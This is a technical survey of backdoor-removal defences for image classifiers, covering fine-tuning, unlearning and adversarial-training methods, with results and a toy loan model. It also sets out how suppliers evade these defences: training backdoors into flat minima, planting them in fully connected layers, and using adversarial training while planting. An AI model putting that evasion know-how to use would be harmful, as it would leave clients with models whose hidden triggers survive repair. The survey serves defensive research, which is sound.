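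Min and colleagues tested this kind of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 against 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate, with poisoning rates of at most 5%. They used 2% clean data and trained for ten epochs. The average attack success rate fell from 87.8% to 0.5%, and the highest after fine-tuning was 3.1%. Clean accuracy fell by one point, to 93.1%. One of the attacks was designed to give triggered and clean images similar features, and its success rate fell from 83.0% to 1.4%. Even with only 50 clean images in total, the overall attack success rate stayed below 2%.

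FST lowered clean accuracy more in larger models. On Tiny ImageNet, with a pretrained Swin Transformer and 5% clean data, it reduced attack success to 0.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 85.2% to 79.7%. The choice of layer also matters. VGG19's classifier has several linear layers, and FST failed when Min and colleagues applied it only to the last one. It worked when they applied it to the whole classifier. A client without the trigger would not have noticed the initial failure.

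The poisoning rate alone cannot explain when plain fine-tuning fails. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Min and colleagues found plain fine-tuning effective, but the Blended attack survived it in the FT-SAM experiments. The two groups used slightly different networks, and the trigger in the FT-SAM experiments was half as strong.

Min and colleagues also tested FT-SAM at these low poisoning rates. The attack success rate was 22.1% on average, and 84.4% for LC at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They used their own simplified version of FT-SAM because the original code was not yet public. This may partly explain the poor result, since *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports that FT-SAM did clearly better than other defences at a 1% poisoning rate.

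### Leaving the region where the backdoor works

Wei and colleagues studied the path that fine-tuning takes. For four networks that they had fine-tuned on all their clean data, they drew a straight line from the supplied weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and measured both losses along it, at the points

θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀), for t from 0 to 2.

Fine-tuning moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. At t = 1, where it stopped, the backdoor loss was still low for every attack except BadNets. Beyond that point, the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success dropped, while the clean loss hardly changed.

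Wei and colleagues call the area around θ₀ in which the backdoor loss remains low the backdoor region. Under their assumption that the backdoor loss starts at a minimum, it rises over small distances by approximately

(t²/2) dᵀHd, where d = θ₁ − θ₀

and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the backdoor loss curves. Going twice as far raises the loss four times as much. This fits a curve that is flat at first and then steep. But the approximation holds only near θ₀, and at a minimum dᵀHd can be zero as well as positive. If the backdoor loss does not curve in the direction of travel, the formula predicts no gain from going further.

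Their method, distance-driven detoxification (D3), makes distance the goal. In its ideal form, the client finds the weights farthest from θ₀ whose clean loss is at most ε. Three difficulties led to the practical version. A network that moves all its weights far away can overfit the small clean set, so D3 measures distance only in the linear layers. Those layers could also gain distance by scaling up all their weights, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged, so D3 fixes their norm. And a strict limit on the clean loss is hard to enforce during training, so D3 charges a penalty for exceeding it. With W now standing for the weights of the linear layers, the client minimises

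−‖W − W₀‖ + λ max(0, C(θ) − ε).

Wei and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and λ to 10. An average loss of 0.1 means that the network typically gives the correct class a probability of about 90%. While the clean loss is below 0.1, training only pushes the weights away from the supplied weights. When the loss rises above 0.1, the second term pulls them back towards weights that classify clean images well.

D3 is closer to FST than the two descriptions suggest. If W and W₀ both have length K, then

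‖W − W₀‖² = 2K² − 2⟨W, W₀⟩,

so making the distance as large as possible is the same as making FST's penalty as small as possible. In a ResNet, whose only linear layer is the last one, the two methods push the same weights in the same direction. They differ in how hard they push. FST always trades the penalty against the clean loss, while D3 ignores the clean loss until it passes the threshold. FST also starts from a random last layer.

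On CIFAR-10, with seven attacks at a 10% poisoning rate and 5% clean data, D3 reduced the average attack success rate from 96.9% to 0.5%, with a clean accuracy of 91.9%. FT-SAM reduced the average to 3.9% in the same tests, but the Blended attack still succeeded 11.6% of the time. D3 also kept success rates at about 2% or less when the poisoning rate varied from 1% to 50%. With 1% clean data, success rates stayed below 3% for the three attacks that Wei and colleagues tried, though clean accuracy against BadNets fell from 90.8% to 88.6%. D3 worked about as well when they replaced the real clean data with 2,500 images from a generative model, which would help a client that cannot collect enough clean examples.

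Clean accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the settings, as it is for the peak learning rate in super-fine-tuning. When Wei and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 40, clean accuracy on the Blended network rose from 92.3% to 92.8%, but attack success rose from 0.2% to 23.4%.

### Unlearning clean data to find what to reset

The fourth method, two-stage backdoor defence (TSBD), tries to locate the backdoor before fine-tuning. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* starts from an odd experiment in which the researchers made a backdoored network forget its ordinary task. They trained it to increase the loss on clean data until its accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. In a separate run, they made the same network forget its backdoor by increasing the loss on triggered images. For each neuron, they added up how far its weights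 had moved:

change of neuron k = sum over its weights of |weight after unlearning − weight before|.

The neurons that changed most in the first run also tended to change most in the second. The client can carry out only the first run, because the second requires the trigger, but can use its results to rank neurons by how suspicious they are. This ranking matched the neurons' actual response to the trigger more closely than the rankings used by four pruning defences, including fine-pruning.

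Unlearning clean images seems to expose a backdoor by strengthening the neurons that respond to its trigger. In the backdoored networks, some neurons had much higher outputs on triggered images than any neuron had in a clean network. Unlearning raised those outputs further but barely changed the outputs on clean images. The TSBD paper suggests that these neurons drown out the rest as they grow stronger, which ruins clean accuracy. It also reports larger gradients in backdoored networks than in clean ones. This is consistent with the tiny gradients in the FT-SAM study, which came from the start of ordinary fine-tuning, when the clean loss was already low. TSBD measures gradients while unlearning drives the loss up.

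In the first stage, the client unlearns its clean data, ranks the neurons and selects the top 15%. It then restores the supplied weights and, within the selected neurons, zeroes the 70% of weights that changed most during unlearning. In tests with four attacks, this left attack success at 0% and clean accuracy between 81% and 83%. The method zeroes only some of each neuron's weights because, when all of them were zeroed, accuracy had fallen to between 70% and 76% by the time the backdoor was gone.

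The second stage restores accuracy through fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning also brought back part of the backdoor, up to 7.6% for SSBA, even though the client's data contained no triggers. TSBD therefore adds a penalty on the size of the gradient:

C(θ) + μ‖∇C(θ)‖.

Computing the gradient of this penalty exactly would require second derivatives. TSBD approximates it by combining two ordinary gradients, one at θ and one a short distance r in the direction in which the clean loss rises fastest:

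(1 − a)∇C(θ) + a∇C(θ + r∇C(θ)/‖∇C(θ)‖).

TSBD uses a = 0.7. With a = 1, its second stage would be sharpness-aware minimisation with the same perturbation limit for every weight, so it is related to FT-SAM. TSBD held the success rate of the SSBA attack to 1.7%.

Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% poisoning and 5% clean data, TSBD reduced the average attack success rate from 97.3% to 2.2%. Average accuracy on clean inputs was 91.7%, slightly higher than in the supplied networks, though this gain is open to dispute. With 0.5% clean data, the attack success rate was 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 86.4%. TSBD barely damaged networks without backdoors.

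It did less well at a 1% poisoning rate. The researchers suggest that a weaker attack has a smaller effect on the weight changes. This is consistent with what Min and colleagues found, which is that triggered and clean images share more features at low poisoning rates, since neurons used for both would be harder to single out. Results also depended on the type of network. On VGG19, the Input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, still succeeded 13.3% of the time.

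Unlearning also cannot change v in the toy model, because it uses the same clean data as fine-tuning and only reverses the sign of the gradient, which is zero for v. TSBD would therefore rank v last and leave it unchanged.

### A supplier who prepares for fine-tuning

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) classes FT-SAM and FST as defences that do not identify backdoor neurons. FT-SAM still assumes that these neurons have large weights, and TSBD assumes that they change most during unlearning. FST and D3 assume less about particular neurons, but they assume that a backdoor cannot survive a large change in the last layers. A supplier who knows about a defence can try to make its assumption false.

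A supplier can train the backdoor into a flat minimum, where the backdoor loss stays low over a wide range of weights. Wei and colleagues built such networks with sharpness-aware minimisation, using a budget that controls how flat the minimum is. They tested several defences on the same networks. The table shows attack success in percent.

| Defence | BadNets, budget 1 | BadNets, budget 3 | Blended, budget 1 | Blended, budget 3 |
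|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 26.3 | 71.2 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Super-fine-tuning | 46.4 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 95.2 |
| FT-SAM | 17.7 | 54.8 | 72.7 | 91.9 |
| FST | 1.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| D3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.7 |

FT-SAM lost most of its advantage over plain fine-tuning. It moves the weights toward flat regions of the clean loss, so it probably changes them little when the supplier has already put the network in one. Super-fine-tuning also did badly, though it may have had too little clean data. FST and D3 did much better, presumably because their penalties push the last layer away from its supplied weights even where the loss is flat. In an earlier version of the paper, Wei and colleagues also tested WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly. At the highest budget, it succeeded 18.9% of the time after FT-SAM and 1.5% after D3.

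*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024) supports the result for FT-SAM, which removed ordinary backdoors in the paper's experiments while keeping clean accuracy high. But most of the backdoors that the researchers had trained into flat minima still had success rates of at least 60% after fine-tuning defences, including FT-SAM.

FST works poorly against the backdoor in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), whose trigger varies with the image. After FST with a clean set 2% the size of the training set, the attack's success rate was still between 31% and 100%, depending on the dataset and the poisoning rate, while every other attack in the comparison fell below 10%. The backdoor seems to be spread across the whole network, because fine-pruning disabled the backdoor only after removing nearly all of a layer's 512 filters, by which point clean accuracy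 had collapsed.

The same experiments suggest that TSBD may also fail against this attack, though they did not test it. A pruning defence that, like TSBD, begins by unlearning clean data found almost nothing to prune, so attack success stayed at 100%. The experiments did not test D3 either. It pushes the same weights as FST, so its strong results against flat minima, which come from the paper that proposed it, may not carry over to this attack.

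FST and D3 should work better against a backdoor that sits entirely in the last layers. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) places one in the fully connected layers and then fine-tunes those layers on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. After 20 epochs, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time in a simple convolutional network and in a vision transformer. In a ResNet-18, its success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3%. The convolutional network's clean accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% in the first epoch, almost to the level of a network without the backdoor, so a client watching accuracy would have thought the repair had worked.

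Those tests used plain fine-tuning and none of the four methods. Re-initialising every layer that holds the backdoor would erase it, but the client does not know which layers those are. If the client applied FST only to the last layer, as Min and colleagues first did with VGG19, a backdoor in the earlier fully connected layers could survive.

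## Adversarial training on clean data

Most of the fine-tuning methods failed on the toy loan model because the field t is blank on every clean application, so the clean data provide no gradient for v. Adversarial training avoids this problem by changing the inputs. The client does not know the input change that acts as the trigger, but can search for changes that do similar harm and train the network to resist them.

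Let δ be a change to an input, such as a number added to each pixel, and let S be the set of changes that the client considers, usually all those below a certain size. The client then solves

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ].

The client alternates between two steps. In the inner step, it keeps the weights fixed and searches S for the change to each example that most increases the loss. In the outer step, it keeps those changes fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. If adding the trigger always amounts to a change in S, the loss on triggered inputs with their correct labels cannot exceed the worst-case loss over S. The client can therefore limit this loss even though it cannot compute it.

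In the toy model with v = 10, raising t to 1 turns the refusal of the applicant with w·x = −4 into an approval. If the client varies t by up to 1, the search finds that change at once. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient for v is then the predicted probability of approval times t, about 0.998 instead of 0. If w·x stays at −4 and the learning rate is 0.01, v drops below 4 after about 700 steps, compared with 183,000 for weight decay. But if the client varies t by at most 0.1, the changed application still scores −3, the loss stays small, and v takes about 171,000 steps to drop below 4.

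### One change for all images

Many triggers are a fixed pattern that works on any image. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, therefore search for a single change that does the most harm across all the clean images:

min over θ of max over δ of H(δ, θ), where H(δ, θ) = average of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) and ‖δ‖ ≤ c.

They first tried simple alternation, using an existing algorithm to find the shared change. Over 20 runs, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and the results differed widely between runs. They give two reasons. First, the algorithm adds up changes found for individual images, and these can cancel out. Second, simple alternation treats δ as a constant in the outer step, which is justified if δ is the exact worst case, but in practice the search stops before reaching it.

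Their method, I-BAU, takes into account that the harmful change itself depends on the weights. If δ(θ) is the change that the search finds for weights θ, the full gradient of the loss is

∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ ∂H/∂δ.

Simple alternation uses only the first term. For the second, I-BAU estimates how the change would shift if the weights moved:

dδ/dθ = −(∂²H/∂δ²)⁻¹ ∂²H/∂δ∂θ.

An iterative solver approximates the result because the full matrices are too large to compute. The formula is exact only where ∂H/∂δ = 0, which also makes the second term zero. When the second term is nonzero, I-BAU therefore relies on the formula as an approximation.

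Zeng and colleagues tested I-BAU on a small VGG network with a poisoning rate of 20% and 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. Before the defence, seven attacks with a single target class had success rates of at least 98%. I-BAU reduced these to between 3.4% and 18.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points. It took an average of 6.8 seconds to bring an attack's success rate below 20%, compared with 80 seconds for NAD. However, these figures depend on when training stopped. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues report I-BAU's results at the point where its clean accuracy matched that of the most effective rival defence, and a client without the trigger cannot tell which defence that is.

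With only 100 clean images, I-BAU cut the success rate of one attack from 100% to 4%, though clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%. Zeng and colleagues prove a bound, for linear classifiers, on how often a change within the size limit causes errors on new inputs, but it guarantees little with so few images. One term of the bound is 3√(ln(1/ξ)/2n), where n is the number of clean examples and ξ is the chance that the bound fails. At ξ = 5%, this term alone adds 37 percentage points to the bound with 100 examples and 5 points with 5,000.

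### Shared adversarial examples

A single change applied to every image is a poor model of a trigger that differs from image to image. Ordinary adversarial training searches for a separate change for each image, but most of the harmful changes it finds are unrelated to the backdoor. *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (SAU; Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the supplied network to find the relevant ones. SAU predates D3, and some of the same researchers worked on both.

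They compare two risks over the clean images that do not belong to the attacker's class. The backdoor risk is the attack success rate. The adversarial risk is the share of these images for which at least one change in S causes an error of any kind. If S contains the changes that the trigger makes, then

backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk.

The gap between the two can be large, reaching 96 percentage points in one run on Tiny ImageNet. Ordinary adversarial training therefore mostly targets errors that the backdoor does not cause. This lowers clean accuracy, while the backdoor risk fluctuates.

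To narrow the gap, the client keeps a fixed copy of the supplied network and trains a second copy, the purified network. A changed image is a shared adversarial example if both networks assign it the same wrong class. If the trigger makes the supplied network assign an image to the attacker's class, it still works on the purified network only if that network assigns the same class. The triggered image is then a shared adversarial example. For these images, the client can ignore changes that make only one network misclassify the image or that lead the two networks to different wrong classes.

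This gives a tighter upper limit on the backdoor risk, but it is exact only if the client knows which images the trigger originally worked on. SAU assumes it worked on all of them. The resulting error is at most one minus the original attack success rate, or 3 percentage points for a backdoor that worked 97% of the time. SAU also includes images from the attacker's target class, because the client does not know which class that is.

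For each batch of clean images, the client carries out two steps.

1. It searches for changes δ that increase 0.01 × (average of the two networks' losses on x + δ) − JS. Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two networks' predicted probabilities differ. The search therefore favours changes that fool both networks and make them agree. It takes five gradient steps, and after each one it brings any pixel that has changed by more than 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, back to that limit.
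2. It updates the purified network to reduce ℓ(f(x), y) − log(1 − p). Here p is the probability that the purified network gives to the supplied network's wrong answer on x + δ. If the supplied network's answer is right, the second term drops out.

The purified network can satisfy the second term by giving the right class or a different wrong one.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiments, the poisoning rate was 10% and the clean data made up 5% of the training set. The table gives attack success rates in percent. Its last column gives the share of triggered images that the network classified correctly after SAU.

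| Attack | As supplied | I-BAU | SAU | Triggered images correct after SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 88.8 |
| Blended | 99.9 | 14.0 | 6.1 | 64.9 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 | 63.4 | 1.3 | 88.5 |
| LF | 99.3 | 21.8 | 4.2 | 81.5 |
| SIG | 98.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 58.0 |
| SSBA | 97.9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 85.8 |
| WaNet | 89.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 90.3 |
| Average | 96.9 | 15.3 | 2.5 | 79.7 |

Average clean accuracy was 91.0% before the defences, 90.4% after SAU and 88.9% after I-BAU. I-BAU did worst against Input-aware, whose trigger differs for each image. This is consistent with I-BAU's assumption of a single change shared by all images, but I-BAU did well against SSBA and WaNet, whose triggers also vary between images. SAU also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%, where plain fine-tuning often fails. After SAU, none of the four attacks tested at that rate succeeded more than 3.7% of the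 time.

The last column shows the effect of penalising only one wrong answer. After SAU, the SIG trigger almost never produced the attacker's class, but the network still misclassified 42% of the triggered images. On German traffic signs, SAU reduced the success rate of the LF attack from 99.6% to 0.4%, yet the network classified only 16.9% of the triggered signs correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 96.1%, which would not have alerted the client to the problem.

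Requiring the model to classify adversarial examples correctly lowers its clean accuracy. Wei and colleagues tested this on Tiny ImageNet by replacing each half of SAU with its counterpart from ordinary adversarial training. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

| Search for changes | Training on the changed images | BadNets | Blended | LF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
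| Shared | Avoid the supplied network's answer (SAU) | 50.6 / 0.3 | 51.5 / 1.0 | 51.3 / 0.7 |
| Shared | Give the correct label | 37.2 / 0.3 | 38.4 / 1.8 | 36.7 / 0.2 |
| Ordinary | Avoid the supplied network's answer | 53.1 / 28.6 | 53.2 / 69.2 | 52.6 / 68.7 |
| Ordinary | Give the correct label | 46.7 / 2.5 | 46.4 / 38.0 | 46.7 / 13.7 |

The shared search reliably removes the backdoors, and the milder training goal preserves accuracy. The limit of 0.2 on changes to the images is large for adversarial training, more than six times the 8/255 common in work on adversarial robustness. A network that has to classify such distorted images correctly gets worse at ordinary ones.

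### Triggers outside the search

The argument for SAU assumes that S contains the trigger's changes. On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced the success rates of five of six attacks to below 1%, but WaNet still succeeded 85.8% of the time. WaNet's warping can change individual pixels a lot even though the picture looks almost the same. Its largest pixel change averaged 0.35 on Tiny ImageNet, above the limit of 0.2 for S, and 0.17 on CIFAR-10, where SAU removed the backdoor.

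Adversarial training can sometimes remove a trigger that lies outside S. SSBA's largest pixel change averaged 0.43 on Tiny ImageNet, more than WaNet's, yet SAU reduced SSBA's success rate to 0.1%. SAU also removed BadNets patches that far exceeded the limit. Wei and colleagues suggest that the search can find a smaller change with a similar effect inside the network. In one BadNets example, the network's internal features for the triggered image were at a distance of 38.8 from those for a shared adversarial example and 80.6 from those for one that was not shared. A single example is weak evidence, and the client cannot tell whether such a smaller change exists for the trigger in its network.

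The client can also search over small spatial distortions, either instead of pixel changes or in combination with them. When Wei and colleagues used only spatial distortions, WaNet's success rate on Tiny ImageNet fell to 0.7%, but BadNets still succeeded 99.8% of the time and SSBA 79.7%. Another version picked at random, for each batch, between spatial distortions and three limits on pixel changes. It brought the success rates of all three attacks below 1% on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 0.9 to 3.5 points lower than after standard SAU.

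Besides lowering accuracy, widening the search further adds to S more shared errors unrelated to the backdoor, and the search may find those instead. The client therefore has to guess both the kind and the size of the trigger. For a language model, the client would have to search over text, where changes have no obvious size.

### Training one inserted layer

I-BAU and SAU adjust the whole network, which is risky when there is little clean data. *Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) keeps the supplied weights fixed and trains one added layer, named after optical filters that let through only light waves with a certain orientation. The layer is a linear transformation that recombines the channels at each position in the image. It initially passes its input through unchanged, and training should make it filter out the trigger's contribution while keeping the rest.

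The search is more specific than in SAU. For each clean image, the client guesses that the attacker's target is the wrong class to which the network currently gives the highest probability, then looks for a small change that pushes the image towards that class. The client then trains the new layer to classify the clean image correctly, avoid the guessed class on the changed image, and give the changed image its correct label.

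With 5% clean data, the neural polarizer reduced the average success rate of eight attacks on CIFAR-10 from 95.2% to 1.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.8%. On Tiny ImageNet, average success fell from 89.9% to 2.2% and clean accuracy from 56.5% to 50.5%. The WaNet attack succeeded only 0.2% of the time on Tiny ImageNet, although the search again covered only additive changes. In the same tests, I-BAU left average success at 6.1% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

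The targeted search helped. With the standard method, which uses it, the LF attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The rate was 17.2% with an untargeted search for each image and 75.4% with one untargeted change shared by all images, as in I-BAU.

Training so few weights also helps when clean data is scarce. With 50 clean images, the inserted layer reduced the attack success rate to 0.2% for BadNets, 9.0% for SSBA and 10.8% for LF, with clean accuracy between 86.9% and 89.5%. I-BAU left the rate above 98% for SSBA and LF and reduced clean accuracy to about 70% or less. Zeng and colleagues reported a far lower attack success rate for I-BAU, 4% with 100 images, but they tested a different attack on a different network with their own settings.

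Zhu and colleagues placed the layer near the end of the network because clean accuracy fell when they put it in the early layers. A linear layer can remove the trigger's contribution only where that contribution is roughly separate from the features needed for the main task. The supplied weights still contain the backdoor, so removing the layer restores the original network.

### Simulating the trigger inside the network

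Another way to avoid guessing what the trigger looks like is to simulate its effect instead. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, published in November 2025, does this in the last hidden layer. Write hᵢ for that layer's output on clean image i and w_k for the final layer's weights for class k. For each class k, the client finds the shortest vector s for which

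(w_k − w_j)·(hᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i.

Adding this s moves every clean image into class k. The problem is easy to solve exactly, because for each other class j only the image hardest to move matters. With ten classes, that leaves nine conditions per class, however many images the client has.

A backdoor should make this shift unusually short for the attacker's class, since the supplier trained the network to assign any image to that class after a small change. The client measures how many standard deviations each class's shift length is from the mean. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the attacker's class was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations below the mean, and the next shortest was never more than 0.6 below. In a network with no backdoor, the shortest was 1.5 below. The client then fine-tunes the network to classify the clean images correctly, both as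 they are and with the shift for the attacker's class added to their hidden outputs.

The table compares the method with SAU and FT-SAM over six attacks, with 5% clean data. Each pair gives average attack success and then clean accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset and network | As supplied | SAU | FT-SAM | Simulated shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.7 / 93.7 | 1.1 / 90.0 | 2.0 / 92.9 | 2.4 / 92.2 |
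| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.5 / 92.2 | 2.6 / 88.2 | 6.5 / 90.3 | 1.7 / 89.4 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 99.0 / 94.2 | 0.1 / 92.9 | 34.1 / 94.6 | 2.4 / 93.9 |

The new method is not clearly better at removing backdoors. SAU left lower attack success rates in two of the three comparisons, but the new method kept one to two percentage points more clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, with no limit on pixel changes, the new method reduced the average attack success rate to 0.4% and WaNet's to 0.02%. Its weakest result was against BadNets on the smaller CIFAR-10 network, where the trigger still worked 10.9% of the time.

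Instead of making an assumption about pixels, the method assumes that the trigger shifts all images in about the same way in the last hidden layer, and that there is only one target class. If a supplier used several targets, perhaps none of their shifts would stand out as unusually short. When the researchers skipped identifying the target and used the shift of a random class at each training step, average attack success on Tiny ImageNet was 3.9% and clean accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 58.9% clean accuracy for the full method. So identifying the target mainly preserves accuracy, at least when there is just one.

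### When the training data are poisoned

Adversarial training can also make a backdoor easier to plant. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) trained networks on poisoned data with and without adversarial training. They poisoned 5% of the training set by putting a small sticker in the corner of images from the target class, leaving the labels correct. Adversarial training raised attack success from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. It also lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 72.4% to 55.5%.

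Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features that networks learn under each kind of training. Ordinary networks use many faint patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the image can erase. Adversarial training makes these patterns unreliable, so the network depends more on features that survive small changes. A sticker survives them, and it always appears with the target label in the poisoned images. This explanation is incomplete, because the success rate of a much subtler trigger, which removed the blue from a small patch, also rose on CIFAR-10, from 33.5% to 72.4%.

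Whether this is a general trade-off is open to dispute. The NeurIPS 2020 meta-reviewer of *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* preferred the narrower claim that robust networks tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with an image's class. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) found that the type and size of the changes used in training matter. Wei and colleagues tested Gao and colleagues' version of adversarial training, which combines several types of change and was designed for poisoned data. It reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack from 74.7% to 2.5% at a poisoning rate of 1%, but only from 95.0% to 92.5% at a rate of 10%.

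The result does not apply directly to a client with clean data. In the experiments of Weng and colleagues, the network could lower its training loss by using the sticker, because the sticker predicted the label. Clean data contain no such examples. In the toy model, poisoned applications with t = 1 and the label "approve" push v up, while the client's search on clean applications pushes it down. If the search never reaches the trigger, clean data push v neither up nor down. A client that collected its data from the open internet has less protection, since any poisoned examples with the same trigger would recreate the conditions of the experiment.

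A supplier can also use adversarial training while planting the backdoor, so that the client's search finds fewer harmful changes. Zhu and colleagues tested four such networks. After I-BAU, the attacks still succeeded between 24.5% and 94.3% of the time, compared with at most 5.2% after the neural polarizer. In a similar test by Wei and colleagues, SAU reduced average success over three attacks from 96.5% to 2.4%. The supplier in that test trained against changes of at most 8/255, far smaller than the changes SAU searches over. The networks it delivered had an average clean accuracy of 77.8%, low enough that a client that knows what accuracy to expect on CIFAR-10 might well have rejected them.

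## How quickly a removed backdoor can be relearned

Most of the defences so far count as successful once the trigger stops producing the attacker's answer, which can happen while much of the backdoor remains. In the toy loan model, the attack on the applicant with w·x = −4 already fails when v has fallen to 3.9, which is still more than a third of its original value of 10. If someone then trains the model on this triggered application with the label "approve", keeping w·x at −4 and using a learning rate of 0.01, the trigger works again after about 20 steps. The same training takes about 500 steps in a model that never had a backdoor, where v starts at 0.

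A backdoor is suppressed if the network no longer acts on the trigger but its weights still make the behaviour easy to restore, and erased if restoring the behaviour is as hard as teaching it to a network that never had it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes suppression in a small network whose output for one feature stays at zero because an internal score is below an activation threshold. The score still carries information about the feature, and restoring a single bias partly exposes that information.

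### Retraining on a few triggered images

Sha and colleagues had already found that a repaired network relearned the BadNets backdoor faster than a fresh network learned it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison systematically in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They tested I-BAU, FT-SAM, FST (which several of them had proposed earlier), the pruning method ANP, and BTI-DBF, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

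The main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. After each defence, the researchers retrained the network for five epochs on about 1,000 images, nearly all of them clean. These included five triggered images for BadNets, one for Blended, ten for SSBA and two for LC, all with the attacker's label.

They retrained two other networks in the same way for comparison. One had never contained a backdoor, and the other had gone through "exact purification". In this method, the client knows the real trigger, adds it to a tenth of its clean images and fine-tunes on them with their correct labels. No real client can do this, but it gives a reference point for thorough removal.

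Before any defence, the attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time. The table shows attack success before and after retraining, in percent.

| Network | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had a backdoor | 0.6 / 0.2 | 0.9 / 8.1 | 0.6 / 1.3 | 0.8 / 1.3 |
| Exact purification | 0.9 / 1.1 | 3.4 / 4.9 | 0.5 / 2.5 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| ANP | 4.2 / 100 | 0.3 / 54.9 | 0.4 / 82.7 | 0.9 / 97.9 |
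| I-BAU | 1.6 / 100 | 5.8 / 100 | 1.6 / 94.0 | 2.5 / 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 / 100 | 2.0 / 78.9 | 4.8 / 72.2 | 3.1 / 97.9 |
| FST | 0.8 / 100 | 0.8 / 99.9 | 0.6 / 85.5 | 0.4 / 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 / 100 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 2.5 / 68.6 | 2.6 / 100 |

The five defences look about as good as exact purification before retraining, but afterwards every backdoor they had removed works more than half the time. In the network that FST had repaired, a single triggered image was enough to bring the Blended attack's success rate back to almost 100%.

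The pattern mostly held for other networks, datasets and poisoning rates. Exceptions included BadNets on a ResNet-50, which returned to only 17.9% after I-BAU, and Blended at a poisoning rate of 1%, which stayed below 1% after ANP.

The test works only when the number of triggered images falls within a narrow range. Min and colleagues kept the number low because more images, such as ten for BadNets, would also teach a clean network the backdoor. The results therefore show that a purified network learns the backdoor from fewer examples than a clean one, but the difference may be small.

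Besides removing the backdoor, exact purification trains the network to give the right answer when the trigger is present, which a network without a backdoor has never learned to do. In the toy model, this training could push v below zero. From v = −10, relearning the backdoor takes about 1,500 steps, three times as many as from zero.

### The straight path back to the supplied network

Min and colleagues explain fast relearning by where the purified network lies relative to the supplied one. They follow the straight line that Wei and colleagues used for D3, but look at the way back from the purified weights θ₁ to the supplied weights θ₀:

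θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ₁, for t from 0 to 1.

At t = 0.5, each weight is the average of its supplied and purified values.

Two networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss L never rises above a straight line between its values at the two ends:

L(θ(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₀) + tL(θ₁) for every t.

A rise above that line is a barrier. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) used such paths to study whether networks rely on the same features of their inputs. They trained some image classifiers on images containing a small box whose position revealed the label, and others on images without the box. They found no barrier-free straight path between the two kinds of classifier, even after reordering neurons to match. Ordinary fine-tuning usually produces a network connected to the original by such a path. Lubana and colleagues therefore warned that fine-tuning on clean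 data may leave a network still relying on the misleading feature.

Min and colleagues measured the share of triggered images on which the attack fails at each point on the path between two networks. They found a barrier between each purified network and its supplied version, but none between the networks from exact purification and those from the other defences. They conclude that the purified networks all lie in one low-loss region and the supplied network in another.

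As the supplied weights were mixed back into the purified networks, the backdoor returned sooner after the ordinary defences than after exact purification. With the ordinary defences, attack success rose above 20% once the supplied weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until they made up about 80%. Min and colleagues infer that ordinary defences stop too early, as soon as the attack fails but while the weights are still too close to the supplied ones.

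The toy model behaves the same way. If purification ends at v = 3.9, mixing in 2% of the supplied weights restores the trigger. The required share is 40% if purification ends at v = 0 and 70% if it ends at v = −10. Min and colleagues found almost no barrier on clean images, so the client would not detect the difference using its own data.

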